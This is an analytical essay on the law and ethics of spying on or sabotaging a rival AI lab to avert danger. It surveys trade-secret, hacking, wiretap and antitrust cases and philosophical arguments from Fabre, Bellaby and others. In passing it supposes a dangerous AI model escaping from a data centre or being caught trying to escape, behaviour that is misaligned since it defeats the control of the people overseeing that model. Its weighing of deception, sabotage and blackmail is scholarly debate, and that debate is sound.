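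OpenAI denies the claims and asked the court in August to dismiss them. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), it argued that Tan had followed normal recruiting practice and that Liu was trying to help a former colleague. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, and to preserve copies of data from 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce that promise, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. He has not decided whether OpenAI stole anything. Still, his remark suggests that a lab that questions recruits about a rival's secrets risks an injunction, even if it describes the questions as ordinary recruiting.

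### Taking a job under false pretences

A watcher with no informant might try to get a job at the rival lab. The best-known American case about this involves two reporters for ABC's *PrimeTime Live* who used false identities and work histories in 1992 to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion. They were trying to expose a danger to the public, and they secretly filmed the areas where staff handled food. The broadcast appeared to show employees mixing expired beef with fresh beef and putting new dates on old fish.

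Food Lion sued over how the reporters had got their footage, not for libel. It alleged fraud, trespass, unfair trade practices and breach of the duty of loyalty that employees owe an employer. The jury awarded $1,402 in compensation, with $1,400 for the fraud and $1 each for trespass and disloyalty. It then added about $5.5 million in punitive damages for the fraud, which the trial judge reduced to $315,000. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), the appeals court threw out the fraud verdict and the punitive damages based on it, leaving Food Lion with $2 for trespass and disloyalty.

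The appeals court found that the lies had not caused the costs Food Lion claimed, because the reporters had done the work they were paid for and the company had no right to expect them to stay. Food Lion also could not recover its losses from the broadcast without meeting the strict constitutional test for defamation. But the judges refused to exempt journalists from ordinary law. They held that the reporters trespassed by filming in non-public areas for ABC, against the interests of the employer that had let them in, although the false applications alone would not have made them trespassers.

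A person planted in an AI lab could owe far more than $2. The reporters took no trade secrets, but a lab's engineers work with them every day and usually sign confidentiality agreements. In a later case, anti-abortion activists posed as a medical research company, signed such agreements to get into conferences, and secretly recorded people connected with Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions. Like the reporters, they said they were exposing wrongdoing. In 2019 a San Francisco jury awarded Planned Parenthood more than $2 million, and an appeals court upheld most of that in 2022.

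Lying to obtain confidential information can also be criminal. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential business information is property, so someone who lies in a call or email to get it could be charged with wire fraud.

### Using an insider

Paying a rival's employee for secrets is plainly industrial espionage. Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, accuses its competitor Deel of paying a Rippling employee in cryptocurrency to take sales leads and other secrets, according to The National Law Review's *Compliance Considerations from Reported DOJ Corporate Espionage Probe*. Deel calls the claims a smear campaign and has sued Rippling for espionage in turn. A federal court in California has largely refused to dismiss Rippling's case. The Wall Street Journal has reported a criminal investigation of Deel, which said it was not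 aware of one.

Rippling is also suing under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written against organised crime. Trade-secret theft is one of the crimes that can make up a "pattern" of racketeering. If Rippling proves such a pattern, it can recover three times its losses. A lab that ran several informants, or ran one for years, could face the same claim.

An employee can also take secrets without being paid in advance. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while pursuing business ventures in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government.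 The judge let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Each of those seven counts carried up to 10 years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The prison term exceeded the normal range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported. The statutory maximums are thus a poor predictor of prison time, though a conviction can end someone's career and cause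 a foreign citizen to lose the right to stay in the country.

### Getting into a rival's computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched an official database in return for money had not broken the act, despite his corrupt purpose, because he was entitled to use that database. Similarly, an AI engineer doesn't break the act by opening a file that the lab lets them open, but may still commit trade-secret theft by copying it. Outsiders can't argue that they were entitled to access, and neither can former employees who go back into the network.

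Suspecting a rival of taking your information does not excuse breaking into its systems either. Chris Correa, a scouting director for the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, repeatedly entered a database belonging to the Houston Astros. He told the court he had wanted to know whether former colleagues had taken Cardinals information to the Astros. The judge compared this to breaking into someone's house to find out whether they had stolen your things. Correa pleaded guilty to five counts and was sentenced in 2016 to 46 months in prison, almost four times Ding's sentence for stealing Google's AI secrets.

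Security researchers sometimes enter systems to show that a thief could do the same. Many companies invite this through bug-bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, but these programmes authorise only the access they describe. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as work aimed at finding and fixing flaws. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it would not protect someone who used a security test as a pretext for reading a rival's plans.

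### The recorder at OpenAI

The Wiretap Act forbids using a device to intercept a conversation between people who reasonably expect privacy. Federal law lets a participant record their own conversation, unless they do it to commit a crime or another legal wrong. But California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to the recording. A visitor who secretly taped a private meeting at a San Francisco lab could break state law without breaking federal law.

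On 30 September 2026, a team searching for surveillance equipment found a recording device in a conference room at OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported that the company traced it to an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October for intercepting conversations, not for trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. He has pleaded not guilty to the single count. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

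In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse still released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Prosecutors asked for his return to custody the next day, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

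Nobody has established why Alfozan would have made the recordings. The original complaint gave no purpose, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Prosecutors have since stressed his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for the country. His lawyer says he has "no special or covert ties" to its government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Nothing public suggests that he was worried about the safety of OpenAI's models.

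The defendant's motive may not matter for this charge. Prosecutors argued that the conduct was criminal whether Alfozan wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The same reasoning would apply to someone who recorded the meetings to warn the world about them.

### Agreeing with other labs to slow a rival

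A lab that finds something alarming while monitoring a rival may want help from other companies, which brings in competition law. A lab may decide on its own to slow its work or refuse to deal with a rival, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two labs pool what they have learned about a third and agree to press chip makers and cloud companies not to supply it, that is a group boycott, and the target could sue for three times its losses. Prosecutors usually save criminal charges for clearer offences such as price-fixing.

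A sincere concern for safety is unlikely to make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful, and left that judgment to Congress. Labs that agreed on a common safety standard would have a better case, because a standard can leave them free to compete. An agreement to hold back a particular company would be much harder to defend.

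European law is slightly more permissive, since it exempts some restrictive agreements whose benefits reach consumers. The labs would have to show that the restriction was indispensable, and if they wrongly relied on the exemption, each could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

AI companies already bring similar cases. xAI and its sister company X accuse Apple and OpenAI of harming competition by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. *OpenAI, Apple lose bid to toss Elon Musk xAI suit over competition* (Mekelburg, 2025) reports that a Texas judge let the case go ahead in November 2025 without explaining why. The case suggests that a lab would readily sue if it learned that its rivals had joined forces against it, although this dispute has nothing to do with safety.

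Two labs that fear a third may lawfully join in asking a regulator to restrain it, provided the request is genuine. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint lobbying, even when its purpose is to hurt a competitor.

### Does a safety motive change the offence?

Criminal law distinguishes what someone intends to do from why they want to do it. Hacking and secret recording require only that the person acted intentionally, so a good motive is no defence to either. It might reduce the sentence, and it might keep the maximum sentence for hacking at one year if the person was not seeking profit or furthering another crime or legal wrong.

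To convict someone of trade-secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A campaigner who copied a lab's files solely to publish evidence of danger might lack the first intention and so not be guilty of this offence. The lab could still sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which has no such requirement. A competitor would find the argument much harder to make, because if it used a rival's secrets to slow that rival, it would normally expect to gain customers or investors, however worried it was about humanity.

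People with good motives can still commit economic espionage, because the offence covers any benefit to a foreign government, including a strategic one. An engineer who secretly took an American lab's files to another country's AI safety agency, hoping that it would act on them, could face this charge, which carries a higher maximum penalty than ordinary trade secret theft. American whistleblower law does protect some confidential disclosures to domestic officials and lawyers.

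The European directive comes closest to a safety defence. Article 5 requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Under the preamble, judges may also excuse a person who had every reason to believe, in good faith, that they met this test. However, research that is frightening but lawful may not count as misconduct, and the defence does not cover a watcher who keeps the information for strategic use instead of revealing it. Article 5 also gives no protection against charges of hacking or eavesdropping.

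### The necessity defence

A defendant can admit an illegal act but plead necessity, arguing that the act prevented something worse. The standard example is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Federal courts in California require the defendant to show that they chose the lesser of two evils, that the harm was imminent, that they reasonably expected their act to prevent it, and that they had no legal alternative. The Supreme Court remarked in 2001 that it was an open question whether federal courts may recognise the defence when Congress has not provided for it.

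Protesters have usually failed this test. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), an appeals court denied the necessity defence to people who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest against American policy in El Salvador. It ruled out the defence for all "indirect" civil disobedience, meaning the breaking of a law that is not itself the object of the protest. The judges reasoned that blocking a tax office could help stop a war only by persuading the government to change its policy, which the protesters could lawfully ask it to do. They also held that a policy Congress had lawfully chosen could not count as a harm under the defence. That last reason carries less weight against someone who acts against a private AI lab, because the lab's research isn't government policy, but the others still apply.

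State courts have sometimes been more open to the necessity defence. In 1987 a Massachusetts jury heard that defence and acquitted the activist Abbie Hoffman, the former president's daughter Amy Carter and others who had protested against CIA recruitment at a university. In 2019 a Washington state appeals court ordered a new trial for a climate activist who had shut down an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity.

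An open attempt to slow an AI lab's work has led to a criminal trial in San Francisco. On 22 February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn and other members of the group Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* quotes a statement in which the group described its protests as "an attempt to slow OpenAI down". Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity and had tried to make Altman testify, but that a judge had quashed the subpoena.

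Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified, but the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts in 2026. According to the Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), the jurors were not persuaded that the danger justified breaking the law. It is unclear whether the judge told them they could acquit her on grounds of necessity. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that the judge then dismissed one count, interference with a business, on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail.

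Someone who spied on a lab would have a weaker case than Kaufmyn. A blockade at least stops people from entering a building, while a copied file or a recording prevents no harm until somebody else acts on it. The spy would also have to explain why openly reporting the danger was not a reasonable alternative. The defence would better suit an engineer who cut the power to a data centre because a dangerous model was about to escape from it.

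## The moral arguments for and against spying to prevent harm

An illegal act can still be right, so the weakness of the necessity defence doesn't show that spying on a dangerous lab would be wrong. People have long disagreed about the morality of spying. Immanuel Kant called it an "infernal art". The ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu thought rulers owed it to their soldiers and citizens to spy on the enemy. All Souls College, Oxford, quotes his view that a ruler who refused to use spies was "completely devoid of humanity".

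*Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), by the philosopher Cécile Fabre, is the most systematic modern defence of espionage. It covers foreign policy, and most of its examples involve states or armed groups. Anyone who wants to use her argument to justify spying on an AI lab therefore has to check whether each step still holds.

### Fabre's argument

Fabre doesn't think that spies have a morality of their own. As Jonathan Parry's review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* explains, she applies to spying the same principles that tell us when we may harm an attacker to defend ourselves or someone else. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

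1. Everyone has fundamental rights to the freedoms and resources that a flourishing life requires.
2. Taking a community's secrets normally wrongs its members, who need some secrecy to stay safe and to govern themselves.
3. People lose this protection if they are responsible for an unjustified threat to someone's fundamental rights, or if they fail to give help that they owe.
4. A much greater good can override the protection of people who haven't lost it.
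5. The spying must be necessary, likely to work and proportionate.
6. Spying that meets these conditions is permissible. It can also be a duty, because we ought to protect others from serious violations of their rights when the cost to us is reasonable.

On this view, people can lose their protection from spying because what others may do to them depends partly on what they ought to do themselves. Suppose a factory owner knows that a tank is leaking poison and ought to tell the neighbours. If the owner keeps quiet, a neighbour who sneaks in to read the gauge does the owner little wrong. Fabre writes that we owe the duty to protect people "to all human beings wherever they reside in the world" (quoted in Gartin 2023, a review of the book for a CIA journal).

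Her narrower definition of espionage covers getting information that others want to keep secret but leaves out covert operations, according to a review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The argument therefore gives much more direct support for watching a lab than for sabotaging one.

Spies rarely know all the facts before they act. Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, separates acts that the facts justify from acts that the available evidence justifies, so a spy can act reasonably on evidence that turns out to be misleading. In her earlier book, she said that the initial grounds for suspicion in mass data collection must come from open sources. She dropped that requirement after David Omand, a former head of the British agency GCHQ, pointed out that an ally or an informant might supply those grounds.

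She sets no minimum strength for the evidence. An intelligence officer may proceed if, in the officer's best professional judgment, holding back is riskier than going ahead. By that standard, even one unreliable report might be enough if the possible harm is very large.

### Spying on companies

Fabre (2023), in *Reply to Critics*, argues that commercial secrets are in principle no more protected from spying than military or political ones, because private companies can also threaten people's basic rights. For example, a poor country could be justified in spying on a drug company that was overcharging it if this would help it negotiate a fair price for life-saving medicines. A government could also be justified in spying on the company that maintains its nuclear reactors if it had good reason to think the company was close to a hostile regime. But Fabre rejects spying that merely helps a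 country's firms beat their competitors.

Ross Bellaby, in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage* (2023), thinks this defence is too permissive. He starts from people's vital interests, which anyone needs whatever their plans in life: physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty and privacy. Intelligence work is valuable because it protects these interests, but it also damages them, so a spy has to consider everyone it affects. A company that loses its secrets to a competitor may have to lay off staff, who then have less to spend. That hurts other businesses and their workers, none of whom has threatened anybody.

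Bellaby thinks it matters a great deal whether a government spies to inform itself or to gain an advantage. Checking on the reactor company harms only some people's privacy, but stealing a technology so that a domestic firm can undersell its inventor works only if the inventor loses. In his main example, two countries depend on one oil supplier, and one of them uses stolen secrets to force the supplier to sell it more oil at a lower price, which leaves the other country short. The doctrine of double effect sometimes excuses harm that a person foresees but doesn't intend. Bellaby argues that it can't excuse the harm in this case, because the plan depends on the other country's loss.

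Fabre concedes most of this. She agrees that much economic espionage seeks only an advantage and is wrong, and she accepts the oil example. But she still thinks a country could use a weapons company's secrets to defend itself without attacking the other side's infrastructure. If research showed that even this use did disproportionate harm to innocent people, she would reject it, along with any military spying that did the same.

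A competing lab has a weak case under either account. If it spies on a rival to slow it down, it intends the rival's loss and will probably gain customers. A campaigner who only wants evidence for a regulator is closer to the government checking on its reactors. But Bellaby's objection weakens as the stakes rise. Layoffs at one company would hardly outweigh thousands of deaths, so for AI, whether the danger is real matters more than how much economic harm the spying does.

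### Testing a private watcher

*Intelligence and the just war tradition* (Bellaby, 2021) adapts six criteria from just war theory: just cause, legitimate authority (who may decide to act), intention, proportionality, last resort, and discrimination between legitimate and illegitimate targets.

A just cause is a threat serious enough to justify the harm that the spying might do. But agencies often spy because they don't know whether there is a threat. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, Seumas Miller (2021) imagines an agency that recruits a disaffected terrorist to find out whether his group can build a radioactive bomb. The group can't, and it murders him for asking, but the agency could not have learned that his mission was unnecessary without sending him.

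Bellaby's solution is to start with methods that do little harm, then escalate or stop depending on what they reveal. According to *Review of The Ethics of Intelligence*, he ranks methods on a six-level ladder, from betrayal and distrust up to death or mutilation. A worrying system card might justify discreet questions to a lab's suppliers, but planting somebody inside the lab would require much firmer evidence.

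Bellaby's requirement about intention is a problem for competitors, because the watcher must use the method for its stated purpose and not for some other political or economic goal. Musk and Zilis would have struggled to meet this test in 2018, because Musk wanted a stronger AI lab of his own. A lab could make its stated purpose more believable by giving everything it learned to a body outside its control, or by accepting the same limits on its own work that it wanted for its rival.

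A proportionality test includes all the harms of an action but only the benefits connected with its just cause. A government can't count a wartime boom in favour of a war, though it must count economic damage against it. A lab likewise can't count the customers it would win by spying, though it should count the mistrust it would cause, which can be considerable. The scholar Ron Dudai argued that informants spread distrust through the communities they live in, and Fabre accepted that recruiting them on a large scale would be wrong if it did the damage Dudai described.

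Miller thinks the last-resort test, which applies to war, is wrong for intelligence, because a government needs information before it can choose between war, sanctions and diplomacy. This reasoning applies to information in general but much less to covert methods. Someone worried about a lab should find out more at once by reading its reports, testing its products and asking it questions. Miller also expects an intelligence officer to choose the less harmful of two methods that would work, such as examining a suspect's phone records instead of hiding cameras in his home.

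### Can a lab be a fair target if it means no harm?

Labs that endanger people usually don't intend to, but we may still act to prevent unintended harm, as when we take away a drunk driver's keys. On Fabre's account, a lack of intent doesn't protect labs from being spied on, because her thesis covers violations of fundamental rights "or risks thereof". Juan Espindola's *Introduction* to a symposium on her book explains that people become fair targets by contributing to the harm that the spying would prevent.

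The threat has to be unjustified, though, and that is harder to show for a lab than for a drunk driver. Surgeons and airlines put people at risk, and we accept this because they take care and do a lot of good. A lab could say the same, and add that a more reckless company would take the lead if it stopped. Its critics could answer that most of the people at risk never agreed to it, and that "someone worse would do it" can excuse almost anything. Who is right depends on how large the risk is and how well the lab controls it, and the watcher doesn't know either of these.

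The duty to help others avoids some of this difficulty. Even a careful lab that discovered one of its models trying to escape would have a duty to tell somebody who could act, but not to give away its training methods. Fabre's argument therefore gives a watcher a much better claim to evidence of danger than to secrets that would help a competitor, even if the same folder contains both.

Junior staff are harder to treat as fair targets. Bellaby suggests that people can lose some protection by holding a particular job or having important information, but the argument he cites is about people who have chosen to work in national security. A recruiter or a new engineer at an AI company has made no such choice. They have little responsibility for the company's decisions, and some may be working to make its models safer. Bellaby would allow only low-level monitoring of people with a slight connection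 to a threat, unless evidence showed they were more involved. For example, someone monitoring the company could read a junior engineer's public posts but not their private messages.

A spy inside a lab would also have to deceive people who have done nothing wrong, such as the receptionist. Fabre argued in her book that an agent living in an enemy commander's household may deceive the commander's innocent relatives only as a side effect of deceiving him. The philosopher Lars Christie objected that the relatives might expose the agent if they learned the truth, and Fabre now accepts that the agent may deceive them deliberately. Miller also thinks that deceiving a terrorist's innocent relative for information might be right, though killing the relative certainly wouldn't be. Both arguments depend on the mission being justified. If it isn't, the spy has wronged everyone they lied to, which at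 a large lab could be hundreds of people.

### Watching to warn and watching to slow

Spying on a lab to slow its work needs stronger justification than spying on it to warn others about it. Miller points out that gathering information usually does less harm than acting on it, so the moral limits on gathering it can be looser. Someone who plans to damage a lab can't rely on those looser limits, because the spying is the first step in that damage.

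Mistaken sabotage also does more harm than a mistaken warning. In the earlier example, a single alarming report still left a 69% chance that the rival was nowhere near the dangerous threshold. If the watcher gave that report to a regulator and it proved false, the main harm would usually be an unnecessary inquiry. Sabotaging the lab on the same evidence would probably mean attacking people who had put nobody in danger. A warning also lets someone else check the evidence before acting.

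However, a warning may achieve nothing if the regulator has no power to act or the disaster is days away. Slowing the lab might then be the only thing that would work. This exception is narrow, because the watcher would need strong evidence both of the danger and of the authorities' inability to stop it.

Fabre also argues that a country planning an unjust war may have a duty to spy on a possible target if this might reveal that the target is civilian. By the same reasoning, someone already determined to sabotage a lab ought to find out first whether it is dangerous, though doing so wouldn't make the sabotage right. The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that people bent on serious injustice often restrain themselves in this way.

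### Lies, promises and friends

Many people object to spying even when it leaves nobody worse off. On a view associated with Kant, deceiving people treats them merely as a means to someone else's ends. A planted employee's colleagues, for example, decide whom to trust and what to say based on a lie. Fabre agrees that deception is normally wrong, but holds that lying to people to stop a threat they pose does not wrong them. This answers the objection for a lab's leaders, if they are responsible for a real danger, but not for every colleague the spy deceives.

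An insider who passes on secrets also breaks a promise. Fabre replies that loyalty has limits, since nobody can validly promise to help a Mafia boss commit crimes. She gives the example of Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist who in November 1939 told the British embassy in Oslo about Germany's military electronics. Fabre thinks he was right to do so, even though he had learned about them through his work for Siemens and nobody had authorised him to reveal them.

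Fabre thinks that loyalty to a group carries no weight once the group is violating basic rights, so a member who betrays it needs no more justification than an outsider who does the same thing. Parry suggests that loyalty might even count in favour of betrayal, since we owe it to people close to us to stop them from becoming wrongdoers. But Mayer's country had just invaded Poland, whereas an engineer who only suspects that a model is dangerous can't be sure that their promise of confidence has lapsed. Such promises would be worth little if suspicion were enough to end them.

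Covert monitoring also invades the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the danger. A recorder in a meeting room would pick up conversations about illness, family and unhappiness at work. Fabre sees no deep moral difference "between ears and bugs", and would normally choose a hidden device over a human agent because it puts nobody in danger of discovery and reprisal. This advantage is smaller in an office, where an infiltrator risks prison but probably not death. Another of Fabre's critics, Alex Leveringhaus, warned that cheap devices may tempt agencies to spy when they would otherwise have hesitated.

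Using friends as sources may be the most tempting of these wrongs in a small industry where people at rival labs know each other. Zilis proposed something similar when she offered to stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI for Musk. People confide in friends because they assume the friend is on their side. If they later learn that a friend was reporting to a rival, they have lost a secret and can no longer tell which conversations were sincere.

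Fabre rules out sexual deception absolutely. She argues that consent to sex is invalid if one person lies about their identity to get it, that sex without valid consent is rape, and that rape is never permissible. Parry thinks this rule may have exceptions. He cites Zheng Pingru, who began a sexual relationship with a senior officer of a brutal secret police force in Japanese-occupied China so that she could gather information and help assassins kill him. Parry finds it hard to believe that she acted wrongly. Even if he is right, his example depends on what the officer had done, and an AI researcher is hardly comparable to him.

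### When everyone's life is at stake

These objections can look trivial to someone who expects human extinction. Most people would lie to a murderer about where the victim was hiding, and Fabre's theory allows a much greater good to override people's rights. It would be absurd for an engineer to keep a confidentiality agreement if breaking it could save everyone alive.

But the same reasoning applies when the act would almost certainly save nobody. With about 8 billion people alive, an act with a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all saves 8,000 lives on average, which seems enough to justify bribery, blackmail or even kidnapping an engineer's child. Anyone who accepts this calculation can excuse almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster.

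The calculation is also unreliable, because spying might make the disaster more likely. If spying has a three-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If the chances are reversed, it causes 8,000 deaths on average. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which chance is larger.

Fabre could reply that her theory permits spying only when it is necessary, proportionate and likely to work. These conditions rule out a great deal, but a private watcher applies them alone, having already decided, as Zilis had about DeepMind, that the danger is grave. Bellaby reports a similar worry that, when ideas are borrowed from the ethics of war, talk of a supreme emergency increases the pressure to act and lowers the moral threshold for doing so.

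The Notre Dame reviewer thinks some prohibitions should have no exceptions. Philosophers can always invent a disaster that only the forbidden act would prevent, as they have done with torture, and the prohibition then becomes one consideration among many. Fabre herself takes it for granted that recruiting children as spies is wrong. The reviewer also worries about what a secret life does to the people who lead it, and warns that "secret power tends to corrupt surreptitiously".

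High stakes can justify breaking a confidence only when there is strong evidence that the danger is real and close, and that the act would help to stop it. Without this requirement, high stakes would justify the same act against any lab that somebody feared.

### The debate over fixed limits

People worried about AI have been debating which moral rules they should keep even when breaking one seems likely to do good. Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses such rules, including the one against assassinating elected leaders. A would-be assassin may be wrong about the consequences. Even if the assassin is right, far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, so it is safer if nobody acts on such forecasts.

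Alexander's post doesn't mention spying. It describes a dispute about strategy between people who want to help the least irresponsible labs win the race and people who want to pause or ban the research. Each side is a little nervous that the other is crossing a moral line. Some advocates of a pause think it may be wrong to support any company racing to build a potentially world-ending technology, even the most careful one. Alexander compares such support to taking a job as a concentration camp guard to be 10% less brutal than the others. Some people who work with the companies worry about mass protest, because its organisers have limited control over who joins and may attract violent people.

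Alexander considers several ways to decide which rules should be treated as fixed. A rule of doing only what everyone could do would forbid assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. A rule against being the first to break a working norm would let Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let a blogger spread misinformation, since so many people already do. He prefers "Don't do something which would be bad if universalized", with an exception where the norm has failed and keeping it would mean losing to an enemy who doesn't keep it. He concludes that neither side is crossing a line, though he is uneasy because similar reasoning might excuse the camp guard.

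Spying on labs is hard to justify under this rule. If every worried person did it, labs would share less, including what they learn about safety. The norm against spying also still works. AI companies often accuse each other of stealing secrets, but the accused deny it rather than defend the practice. Alexander similarly thinks that several attempts to kill Donald Trump don't show that the norm against assassination has failed. A lab would have a better claim to the exception if a rival really were stealing its secrets. But suspecting the Astros of such theft did not excuse Chris Correa's hacking of them, and a lab can usually protect itself with a lawsuit and better security.

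*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether people break a rule depends on what they believe. For example, someone who says something false but believes it is true isn't lying. This argument helps defend researchers who sincerely think their work makes AI safer, because they aren't knowingly endangering anyone. It helps defend a spy much less, because people who give a false name know that it is false, however sincerely they fear the lab.

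Violence is the limit that people concerned about AI discuss most urgently. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, also on LessWrong, argues almost entirely from consequences. It predicts that attacks on AI developers would make the whole safety movement look extremist, end any hope of cooperation with China and frighten the labs' leaders into moving faster. It also predicts that labs would cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security risks. If a lab caught a safety campaigner spying on it, some of these effects would probably follow in a milder form.

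One commenter condemned violence but thought the post would not dissuade anyone tempted by it. They objected that the post considered attacks on researchers but not on data centres or chip factories, and argued that radical environmental groups had done little harm to mainstream climate campaigners. Another pointed out that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to correct the post's mistakes. The author admitted leaving out the best case for violence for fear that people would take it out of context.

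If the moral case against violence rested only on such predictions, it would weaken whenever a prediction looked doubtful. The belief that killing researchers is simply wrong doesn't depend on them, and people who hold it need not take an equally absolute view of spying. A rule against all deception would condemn both Mayer and the reporters who lied to get jobs at Food Lion, but someone who would never excuse a bombing might still admire either.

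Absolute limits make more sense for the gravest methods, such as violence, blackmail and sexual deception. Fabre would dispute the inclusion of blackmail, because she thinks a spy may sometimes threaten to expose an official's private life if the threat makes him do what he already ought to do. For lies and broken confidences, a strong presumption against them fits the examples better than an absolute ban. It would have allowed Mayer to go to the embassy, but it would stop a watcher who had heard only one alarming report.

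## Who may decide to act against a rival

Mayer went to the embassy without asking anyone's permission, and few people now think he should have asked. But someone with much weaker evidence about an AI lab may feel just as certain as he did, so it matters who checks that judgment before anyone acts on it.

### Why states claim a right to spy

International lawyers have long disagreed about whether spying in peacetime is legal, illegal or neither. Lubin (2020), in *The Liberty to Spy*, argues that states have a right to do it, because no world government exists to warn them of threats and even international institutions depend on their members' intelligence. He calls this a "liberty right", meaning that a state may spy but other states have no duty to tolerate it. States may use the right only to protect national security or to increase international stability and cooperation, and spying to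 advance corporate interests abuses it. On this view, a government that spied on a foreign AI lab merely to help a domestic one would exceed its rights, and the domestic lab has no such right at all.

There is a moral case for leaving these decisions to states. Bellaby argues that whoever authorises spying must represent the community whose interests are at stake and be able to weigh the evidence without personal bias. States usually have the experience and the mandate. An AI lab may understand the technology better than any government, but the public didn't choose its directors and can't remove them.

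Oversight means that someone who gains nothing from the operation also judges it. American police who want to search an office normally have to show a judge good reason to expect evidence there and say what they are looking for. Legislators can question an intelligence agency afterwards and cut its budget. Omand, the former GCHQ head, thinks agencies should also record who authorised each operation, so that courts and Parliament can later review whether it should have gone ahead. A private spy has an incentive not to keep such a record, because it could become evidence at a trial.

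These checks often work badly. Bellaby notes that governments have covered up wrongdoing to avoid embarrassment, that lawmakers depend on the executive for secret information, and that judges tend to accept the executive's claims about national security. When a court sits in secret, outsiders can't challenge its reading of the law. Bellaby proposes a panel of experts, confirmed by the legislature after a public debate, that would review operations as they happen and could publish its findings. Such a panel would make state spying more accountable, but it wouldn't give a private actor the authority it lacks.

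### When the state fails to act

Fabre thinks an act can be justified without authorisation. People may, for example, spy on a totalitarian regime before they have formed any organisation that could speak for its victims. In earlier work on war, she allowed insurgents to act without authorisation if they had good reason to believe their fellow victims would consent, and if they set up ways for those victims to hold them to account afterwards. But she agrees with Omand that a society has a moral duty to regulate spying by law where it can. In a democracy, a campaigner can ask fellow citizens to restrain a lab, and so has less excuse for presuming their consent.

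Bellaby makes a broader case for private action in his work on political hackers. He argues that people give up private violence in return for the state's protection, so the state's authority depends on its protecting them. If it fails, whether through negligence, weakness or lack of will, it loses its authority in that instance, and others may do what it should have done. He thinks this can happen when the state doesn't enforce good laws, hasn't passed them, or enforces unjust ones. Hackers who uphold a law that officials are ignoring can appeal to a rule the community has already accepted.

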